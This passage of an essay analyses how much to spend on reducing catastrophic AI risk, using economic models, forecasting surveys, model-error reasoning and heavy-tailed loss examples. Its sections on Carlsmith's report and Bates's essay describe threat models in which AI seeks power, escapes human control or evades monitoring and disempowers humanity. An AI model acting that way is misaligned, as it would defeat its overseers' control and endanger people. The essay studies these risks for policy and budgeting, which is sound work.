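where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction, or utility, that consumption brings. At the best choice, the last dollar does equally well in either use:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

The left side is the utility the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what the same dollar buys as mitigation, namely a slightly better chance of living the rest of a life. Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it into a product of three numbers:

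*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation. The elasticity *η*, which measures effectiveness, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption, is *v*. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

Jones makes a rough estimate using values he considers low. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts 1% of American GDP at about $300 billion a year, so 1.8% would be more than $500 billion a year.

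A fuller answer needs a curve that links total spending to risk. Jones uses

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*).

Without any spending the risk is *δ*₀. Money can remove at most a fraction *φ* of it, and *α* sets how quickly. In the baseline the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that half. With these values the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

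| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

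Better technology can reduce the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimum falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

Because the right values are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. On this curve, it was usually either large or zero. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and somewhere in between in only about 2%.

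### When the optimum is zero

A third of the simulations therefore support the argument from low probability. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more utility than it brings. Jones writes the condition approximately as

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, *T* is the length of the period in years, and *W* is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which give 3, so spending is worthwhile. Lower the risk from 1% to 0.1% and *W* falls to 0.06. The product is then 0.3, and the optimum is zero.

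Solving the model without the approximation shows that spending is justified only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.05% a decade, a fifth of the threshold. The AI experts' median of 3% comes to about 0.39% a decade, which is above the threshold, and the optimal spending is then about 5.6% of GDP a year. Someone who trusts the model would recommend spending either nothing or well over a trillion dollars a year, depending on which group's median they used.

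### Testing the result

A more basic problem with the percentages, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper, is that the spending can exceed its benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP would cost each American about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. It would lower the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life.

The mismatch seems to arise because the spending lasts ten years but the model counts only one year of its cost. When all ten are counted, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the baseline, so optimal spending is zero even at a 1% risk. The risk needed to justify any spending rises tenfold, to about 2.4% over the decade, and the forecasts of both the superforecasters and the AI experts fall below it. The rough estimate of optimal spending also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $54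 billion.

So far, this result favours the argument from low probability. But it also depends on three other assumptions, two of which weaken that argument.

Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time makes little difference. The superforecasters gave a risk of 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% in total, which leaves about 0.07% a decade for the second half of the century. That is still below the lower threshold of 0.24%. The answer changes only for someone who expects nearly all the risk to fall within a single decade. In Jones's original accounting, a 0.38% risk in one decade would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year during that decade.

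Counting only extinction leaves out the risk of dying in a smaller disaster. A disaster that kills one human in ten adds a tenth of its probability to everybody's risk of death. If the chance of one is 2% a decade, it adds 0.2 percentage points, four times the superforecasters' average figure for extinction. Reducing the risk of smaller disasters can by itself justify a programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. Those measures include prototype vaccines and systems for detecting unknown germs, which would also help if somebody used AI to engineer a virus.

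The answer depends most on how risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that removing half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, and on his curve the first measures are not much more effective than later ones. The first $10 billion would therefore remove only about one part in 9,000 of the total risk. Early spending may achieve more in real safety programmes. For example, a company that has never checked its models for hidden dangerous abilities might learn a lot from the first few million dollars of testing.

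At the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.05% chance of extinction per decade, a $10 billion programme would have to remove 1.7% of the risk to justify its cost. A 0.05% chance of extinction means 165,000 American deaths on average. Even with the lowest value of a statistical life that Shulman and Thornley use, $7 million, and a steep discount of 7% a year for ten years, removing the whole risk would be worth about $590 billion to Americans alone. The 1.7% needed to break even is about 150 times the reduction that Jones's curve allows, but it is not an extravagant claim for the first $10 billion.

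Jones's rough calculation illustrates the same point. It assumes a constant elasticity, which implies that the first dollars are extremely effective, so optimal spending is never zero. At a risk of 0.05% a decade, optimal spending is 0.09% of GDP, or about $2.7 billion a year when spread over ten years. With his exponential curve, optimal spending at the same risk is zero.

If the probability is low enough, however, even a programme that eliminates the risk can cost more than it is worth. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million. Removing that risk entirely would save 330 American lives on average, worth $2.3 billion at $7 million each. By this measure, a $10 billion programme that did so would not be worthwhile for American taxpayers unless it also prevented other harms or kept reducing the risk after 2030.

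### A case without future generations

People who want more spending on catastrophic risks often argue that losing the enormous number of people who might live in the future would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley object that, by this reasoning, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters in a democracy would not accept. They argue instead from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use for road safety.

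They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85% a decade, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

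Against this, Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money goes to biology, including a network that would search waste water for new germs. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. The calculation has four steps:

1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
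2. At least five-ninths of humanity dies in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the $400 billion cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if people born later are not counted. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost if the calculation uses the government's main 2021 value of a statistical life ($11.8 million), a 3% discount rate, and the 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

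The argument depends mostly on its first step, the claim that the measures would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This judgement depends on the original risk. A cut of 0.1 points removes about 5% of a 1.85% risk, but someone who thinks the risk is only 0.1% would have to believe that the measures remove all of it.

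A fairer assumption for a sceptic is that the package removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. If that share is 5%, the package breaks even when the total risk is about 1.24% a decade, and if it is 27%, the equivalent of a 0.5-point cut, at about 0.23%. Someone who puts the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war well below 0.2% a decade could therefore reject the package as a way of preventing global catastrophes, even assuming the 27% reduction. But they could not reject the AI part for the same reason, since it accounts for at most a fortieth of the total cost and nobody has estimated its effect separately.

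### The price of removing the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much larger sums. They imagine a planner acting for humanity in a world where AI has taken over all important decisions. There is a 1% chance that the AI's goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies at once. If that does not happen, there is a 1% chance that the goals go wrong later and everyone dies after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks.

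The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would give up about 25% of consumption. A very patient planner facing faster growth would give up more than 98%. These figures assume fairly low risk aversion. With the higher risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner think realistic, the planner would give up almost everything.

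The sums are so much larger than Jones's for three reasons. The planner cares about an endless future in which people grow ever richer, so extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of people now alive. The payment removes the risk completely. And 10% is the most the planner would pay to do that, rather than the best amount to spend.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger would justify giving up 10% of consumption. This does not follow from their own figures. They represent LeCun's view as a 50% chance that AI able to do every job arrives and then a 1% chance that it takes over. The planner would face the two 1% risks only if both happened. The overall probability of doom is therefore about 0.01%, roughly 200 times lower than the combined risk of about 2% that the planner pays to remove. If willingness to pay falls roughly in proportion,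 the lowest amount they calculate drops from 12% of consumption to about 0.06%. That is far less than 10%, though still more than $10 billion a year for the United States alone.

### What safety work achieves inside an AI company

Jones and the others treat spending as a sum of money that somehow lowers a probability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks more closely at one thing the money buys, computing power (compute). In Gan's model, a leading AI company starts by using 50% of its compute to make its AI models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Over 18 months, its AI models go from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top human experts at everything.

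Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies every later danger by *e*^(−*S*). The rate at which knowledge accumulates depends on the safety share of compute, *s*:

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the company already has in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

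A regulator then allows the company to divert compute from its customers to safety, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the company raises the share of compute used for safety to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and reduces the share as its models improve, customers lose the same amount of service but the probability falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes afterwards.

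Anyone who argues from low probability would consider a starting probability of 75% far too high, so Gan also tries lower ones. The front-loaded plan cuts 25% to 14%, 10% to 5.3% and 5% to 2.6%. It removes roughly half of the risk each time because knowledge reduces every danger in the same proportion. For the same cost to customers, the plan lowers the probability by about a tenth as many percentage points when it starts at 5% as when it starts at 75%.

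These figures rest on a worked example, not on measurements of how well safety research works. Gan takes the 75% from the example, which is by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also sets the effectiveness of safety research to match the example, so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If a pause would achieve less than that, the extra compute would also achieve less than these figures imply.

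### Objections

**The value of a statistical life may be harder to apply to large risks than to small ones.** It is estimated from people's choices about risks such as 1 in 10,000. Most people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size could not pay $1 million to avoid a risk of 1 in 10. Jones allows for this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption reduces welfare more than the last. The problem also matters little for the low probabilities of extinction considered here, because a risk of 0.05% a decade is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is close to the risks that the surveys and wage studies cover.

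Another worry is that human extinction may not be the same thing as the death of all individuals. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this question at a conference in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a commentary on Jones's paper. People who buy a safer car expect their families and the rest of the world to carry on if they die anyway, so their choice doesn't show what they would pay to prevent human extinction.

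Growiec and Prettner suspect that the usual price put on reducing the risk of death is too low for risks that could kill everyone. A population can replace individuals who die but cannot recover from losing everybody at once, so evolution should favour more caution about shared risks than about separate ones. However, people may not actually have the preferences that evolution would favour, so a government that wants to follow its citizens' wishes would have to survey them.

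**Effectiveness is assumed, not measured.** This is the most serious objection, and it applies to all four calculations:

| Work | What the spending achieves | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | A year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk | Chosen as a baseline, then varied at random |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points | The judgement of the two writers |
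| Growiec and Prettner | The payment removes the whole risk | Built into the question |
| Gan | Doubling safety compute speeds up learning by a fifth | Chosen, and combined with a scenario's guess about a pause |

On Jones's curve, $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure is 5%, about twelve times as much, and their preferred figure is five times that, or about 60 times Jones's. A 60-fold difference in effectiveness changes a programme's value as much as a 60-fold difference in the probability does. Forecasters have argued for years about the probability, but nobody has run a comparable tournament on what safety spending would achieve.

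Lashkari adds that it is unclear what the money would be spent on. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and roughly how it slowed the virus. Many proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how quickly companies develop AI, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to build less AI. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, whose dangers are more concrete and easier to predict. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting them.

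Jones responds by trying a wide range of values for how effective the spending is, and most of his runs still favour spending. But a random draw between "useless" and "very effective" reflects ignorance and cannot replace evidence. It also treats safety spending as one thing, when installing proper locks on a server room has little in common with funding a new theory of machine goals. An organisation can often estimate well enough how much the locks help, for instance by hiring people to try to break in before and after they are installed. Not knowing whether the theory will help is no reason to reject the locks.

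**Money may not be the main constraint.** Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working in 2022 on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The number has grown since, but a budget of 1% of American GDP would have given each of them several hundred million dollars a year. They could not have spent it well, because training researchers takes years and some experiments can't be run until the models they test exist.

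Time is another limit in Gan's model. Half of the learning needs no extra compute, so slowing capabilities work also reduces the danger by giving researchers longer to learn before each new level arrives. If nine-tenths of the learning needed no extra compute, slowing down would be the cheaper way to add safety, however much customers would gain from an early finish. But delay also adds danger, because the company operates each risky model for longer. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, this added danger would outweigh the gains from the extra time.

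"Spending" in these models includes anything people give up, so the large sums are meaningful even when researchers are scarce. Most of the 4% of GDP in Jones's example was lost business, and hardly any was a budget for fighting Covid. A country could likewise "spend" 1% of GDP on AI safety by accepting slower progress, without hiring anyone. A company might not accept such a loss, since most of the people it would protect are not its customers or shareholders.

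The objection is strongest against plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a small field within a year or two. It hardly applies to a $20 million programme that already has a plan, a team and computers.

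## What if the low estimate is itself uncertain?

A manager who rejects a safety programme because the chance of disaster is 1 in a million trusts the reasoning behind that figure. If that reasoning has even a 1% chance of being wrong, the possibility of error can matter far more than the figure.

### Model error

An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

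*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a million to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

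A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They divide errors into three kinds: a wrong background theory, a wrong model of the particular case, and a slip in the calculation. Lord Kelvin made the first kind when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made the second kind. They understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Anthropic made the same kind of error when it assumed, in its February verdict on biological weapons, that its filters were running.

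The correction is large only when the original estimate is tiny. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000, adding 1 in 10,000 raises it by a tenth. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, so someone with an argument that disaster is 99.9% certain should also allow for a flaw in it.

At 1 in a million, the earlier $20 million programme, which removes a tenth of the risk of a $500 billion loss, would save $50,000 on average. If model error raises the probability to 1 in 10,000, the programme would save $5 million, a hundred times as much but still less than it costs. Even $5 million may be an overestimate. If the argument for the low estimate is flawed, the danger probably comes from something the analysts overlooked, and a programme built around the dangers they foresaw might not reduce it by a tenth. Paying someone to look for the flaw may be a better use of the money.

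### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

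The safety analysis for the RHIC, an older American collider, contained a faulty argument. The analysis put the chance of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. It took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. They corrected for this and obtained a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, so the analysis's conclusion held up.

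For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from the number of expected deaths society might accept. The end of the world would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given good reasons for a figure that low, and they asked for more analysis by a wider group of experts.

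The obvious objection is that the 0.15% limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the quantity it limits. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the risk would be if the argument failed. Anyone who wants a larger total can therefore guess a higher risk. In the example of 1 in a million, lowering that guess from 1% to 1 in 100,000 reduces the total from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in a million, so the correction almost disappears.

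One reasonable way to limit the guessing is to ask what one would believe without the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of someone who calculates that Bob's lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning. That person may have misunderstood the lottery, and it may even be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still tiny. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that although dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, not dropping it might too.

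Unlike with the pencil, people have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe. If a company's safety argument fails, the company could fall back on outside forecasts. Suppose the argument puts the chance that the company's models will cause human extinction by 2030 at 1 in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction from any AI by that date. If their figure is used as the risk when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 3 in a million, which is three times the company's estimate rather than a hundred times.

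Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Mangano and his co-author Steven Giddings did something like this for the LHC. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and that a stable one would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which is unlikely. If both arguments failed, they said, the survival of very dense stars still showed that the Earth was safe. Independence is harder to achieve in an AI company, where several arguments may all assume that the model cannot evade monitoring. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation and setting up a "red" team to argue that the danger is real.

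### Why the mean matters

Often the problem is a wide range of defensible figures rather than one figure that might be wrong. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a disaster lies somewhere between 1 in a million and 10%, and considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely. The true value is then as likely to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1% and 10%. For a range from *a* to *b* spread in this way,

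median = √(*ab*) and mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The median is 0.03% and the mean is 0.87%, about 27 times as high. The median is the wrong number to use for a spending decision, even though the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

Suppose you pick one of two bags at random and draw a ball from it. One bag has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 49. The chance of drawing red is 25%, the mean of the two, even though neither bag contains 25 red balls and you draw only once. An uncertain probability of disaster works the same way. Each possible value contributes its own expected loss, weighted by how likely that value is, and these add up to the mean probability multiplied by the size of the loss.

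Using the mean instead of the median can reverse a decision. The $20 million programme saves about $16 million at the median, so a manager should reject it, but it saves about $434 million at the mean.

Nine-tenths of that mean comes from the possibility that the risk is between 1% and 10%. If better evidence lowered the top of the range from 10% to 1%, the mean would fall to 0.11%. Extending the bottom from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would lower it only to 0.54%. Someone who wants to show that a programme is unnecessary should therefore explain why the high estimates are wrong, rather than find more reasons why the risk might be tiny. A careless high figure can also inflate a budget, so a company should not put 10% at the top of its range just because someone has suggested it.

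### Combining other people's forecasts

A plain average is less clearly the best choice when the estimates come from different people. The main alternative is the geometric mean of their odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 1% becomes 1 to 99. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.2%.

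*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average of probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. A reader objected with a lottery example in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one badly mistaken person says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a very good investment.

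Other readers pointed out that the geometric method has done better on real forecasting questions. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that, under certain assumptions, the method gives the same result as properly updating one's beliefs after learning what the others think. In the standard setting they consider, plain averaging can do this only in trivial cases.

These results apply to different situations. The geometric method may be a good way to combine forecasts from people who have all weighed the evidence sensibly. The plain average is right when the numbers come from rival theories, exactly one of which is true, and nobody knows which. However a company arrives at the range of possible risks it believes in, it needs the mean of that range to calculate its expected loss. A manager who thinks each respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers is equally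 likely to be right should use the survey's mean of 16.2%, not its median of 5%. A manager who thinks many of the high answers were careless has a reason to use a lower figure than the mean.

### Multiplying steps

Many low estimates come from breaking a disaster into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 60% give 4.7%, and six at 80% give 26%. None of these inputs looks extreme, yet the highest result is nearly 17 times the lowest.

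In an influential 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe in six steps. The first three were that people would be able to build highly capable AI agents by 2070, that they would have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. The other three were that some of these systems would seek power in harmful ways, that they would end up disempowering nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to about 10%. Progress since 2021 has made the first step look much more likely, so the report is best read today as a record of what a careful person believed at the time.

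Critics call the danger in this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate and gave him a 50% chance at each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that these figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination once Trump had passed four stages. Betting markets by then gave him 74%. Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, because Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

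When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps has a probability of 0.9 if it is hard and 0.3 if it is easy. Multiplying the average probability of 0.6 across all six steps gives 4.7%. But the true probability is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.3⁶, or about 27%. It is higher because, if the first few steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, which makes the remaining steps likely too.

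Another error is to treat a step as necessary when the disaster could happen without it. Some people also avoid probabilities above 90% because they sound overconfident, and over six steps that caution can make the final estimate much lower.

Decomposition is still valid, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, provided that each one takes the earlier ones into account. Setting out the steps also lets critics say which number they dispute. The opposite method, listing many ways a disaster could happen, can mislead just as badly, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. For example, someone who lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance gets a 47% chance of disaster overall. If they instead assume that humanity will survive only if six safeguards all hold, and give each an 80% chance of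 holding, they get a 74% chance of disaster.

A company can check for these errors by estimating the risk both ways and also asking for the total directly. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, the company does not yet have a reliable estimate.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps and treats those probabilities as uncertain. It reports a risk of about 1.6% that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds AI with broadly human-level abilities. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest for challenges to the views of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

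Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The typical answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. About half of the simulations therefore gave a risk below 3%. About 5% gave a risk of at least 50%.

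The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in these simulations. The plain average of the same results is about 9.7%, six times as high. Readers of the essay soon objected that a funder should use the plain average. Bates's distribution gives a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, and that possibility alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

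The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extremely low answers. A single answer of 0% would have made the mean zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. When a reader asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, he removed the lowest tenth, and the geometric mean rose to around 7%.

The random mixing also treats answers to different questions as unrelated. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain, but the simulations combine one person's pessimism with another's optimism. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are connected this way. If they are, even 9.7% may be too low. Respondents gave 23.2% when asked directly for the overall risk, fairly close to the 18.7% from multiplying their typical answers, so breaking the problem into steps does not seem to have distorted their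 views much.

Bates replied that his main point was that funders should look at the whole distribution, not which average they should use. The best plan for a world where the risk is 1% may differ from the best plan for one where it is 50%. That is a good reason to find out which world we live in, but his simulations may not describe possible worlds, since they mostly reflect disagreement between 42 people. If all 42 had answered 50% to every step because they had no idea, the distribution would have shown no uncertainty.

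The essay gives little support for refusing safety spending. Bates writes that a 1.6% risk of catastrophe is not low, and that most safety work that was worth its cost before his analysis would still be worth it afterwards.

### When no single probability is defensible

A company may not even know which parts of its range are more likely. It then cannot calculate a mean, because that requires weighting each part by its likelihood. Refusing to choose a number does not avoid the problem, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about both AI and the *Challenger* disaster, where the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

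In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, called maxmin expected utility. A person following it lists every probability that seems defensible, works out each option's average result under each one, and chooses the option whose worst average is highest. This is less extreme than the maximin rule that Tokson recommends, which ignores how likely each outcome is.

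For the $20 million programme, with a range from 1 in a million to 10%, the choice of rule determines the budget:

| Number the company relies on | Probability | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest defensible estimate | 0.0001% | $50,000 |
| Median | 0.03% | $16 million |
| Mean | 0.87% | $434 million |
| Highest defensible estimate (maxmin) | 10% | $5 billion |

Maxmin is expensive because it gives the low estimates no influence at all. The company would still pay $5 billion if nineteen of its twenty advisers thought the risk negligible, as long as it considered the twentieth's higher estimate defensible. Applying the rule separately to many threats would soon exhaust any budget, because it would treat each threat as if the most worried expert were right. Whoever decides which estimates are defensible would in effect decide how much to spend.

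Applying maxmin also does not always lead to choosing the safeguard. A pause in AI development might reduce the danger from one company but let a less careful rival take the lead. If the rival is very dangerous on some defensible estimate, the pause has a bad worst case too, and applying maxmin could lead to continuing development.

Under a milder rule, minimax regret, the company compares how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. If it buys the $20 million programme and the risk turns out to be 1 in a million, it has wasted nearly $20 million. If it declines and the risk is 10%, it has given up an expected saving of $5 billion to keep $20 million. The rule therefore favours buying at any price up to about $2.5 billion. As with maxmin, the result depends heavily on the top of the range.

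Companies can sometimes avoid choosing between these rules by looking for a policy that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Better protection for model weights is a good candidate. If the chance of a $1 billion theft is 1 in 20, as in the earlier example, a $10 million security programme that halves that chance saves $25 million on average. The programme pays for itself even if the risk of extinction is zero, and it is worth more if that risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same test to government policies.

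That test is too strict to be the only one, though. Measures worth buying at 1 in a million may do almost nothing about a 10% risk, and stronger measures will often fail the test. The $20 million programme fails because it loses money whenever the risk is below 1 in 2,500. But it can lose at most $20 million, and at the top of the range it saves $5 billion. A company that can easily afford that loss can see that the programme is a good bet without knowing the exact probability, unless it has strong reasons to rule out the upper part of the range.

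## How do heavy-tailed losses change the budget?

In the earlier examples, the $20 million programme guards against a disaster with a fixed loss of $500 billion. Real losses vary in size, and for some dangers they are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases make up a large share of the expected loss. Past experience is a poor guide to such losses because it usually doesn't include these extreme cases.

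### A worked example

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is *m*, the chance that an incident costs more than *x* is

(*m* / *x*)^*α*.

The tail exponent *α* determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The average loss is *αm* / (*α* − 1) if *α* is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and the exponent is 1.1. The average incident then costs $11 million, although half of all incidents cost less than $1.9 million. About 1 in 2,000 incidents costs more than $1 billion. Those incidents cost $11 billion on average, so they contribute about $5.5 million, or half, of the expected loss per incident.

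A company with ten such incidents a year will have recorded 100 after a decade, and there is about a 95% chance that none of them exceeded $1 billion. A budget based on such a record leaves out half the risk. The company would need about 6,000 incidents, which would take 600 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing one that large.

Estimating the exponent from the 100 incidents would help only a little, because the margin of error would be about 0.2 in either direction. With an exponent of 1.3, the average loss is $4.3 million, and incidents above $1 billion account for 13% of it. With an exponent of 0.9, the average is infinite. Real losses must have a ceiling, so in that case the expected loss depends on where the ceiling is.

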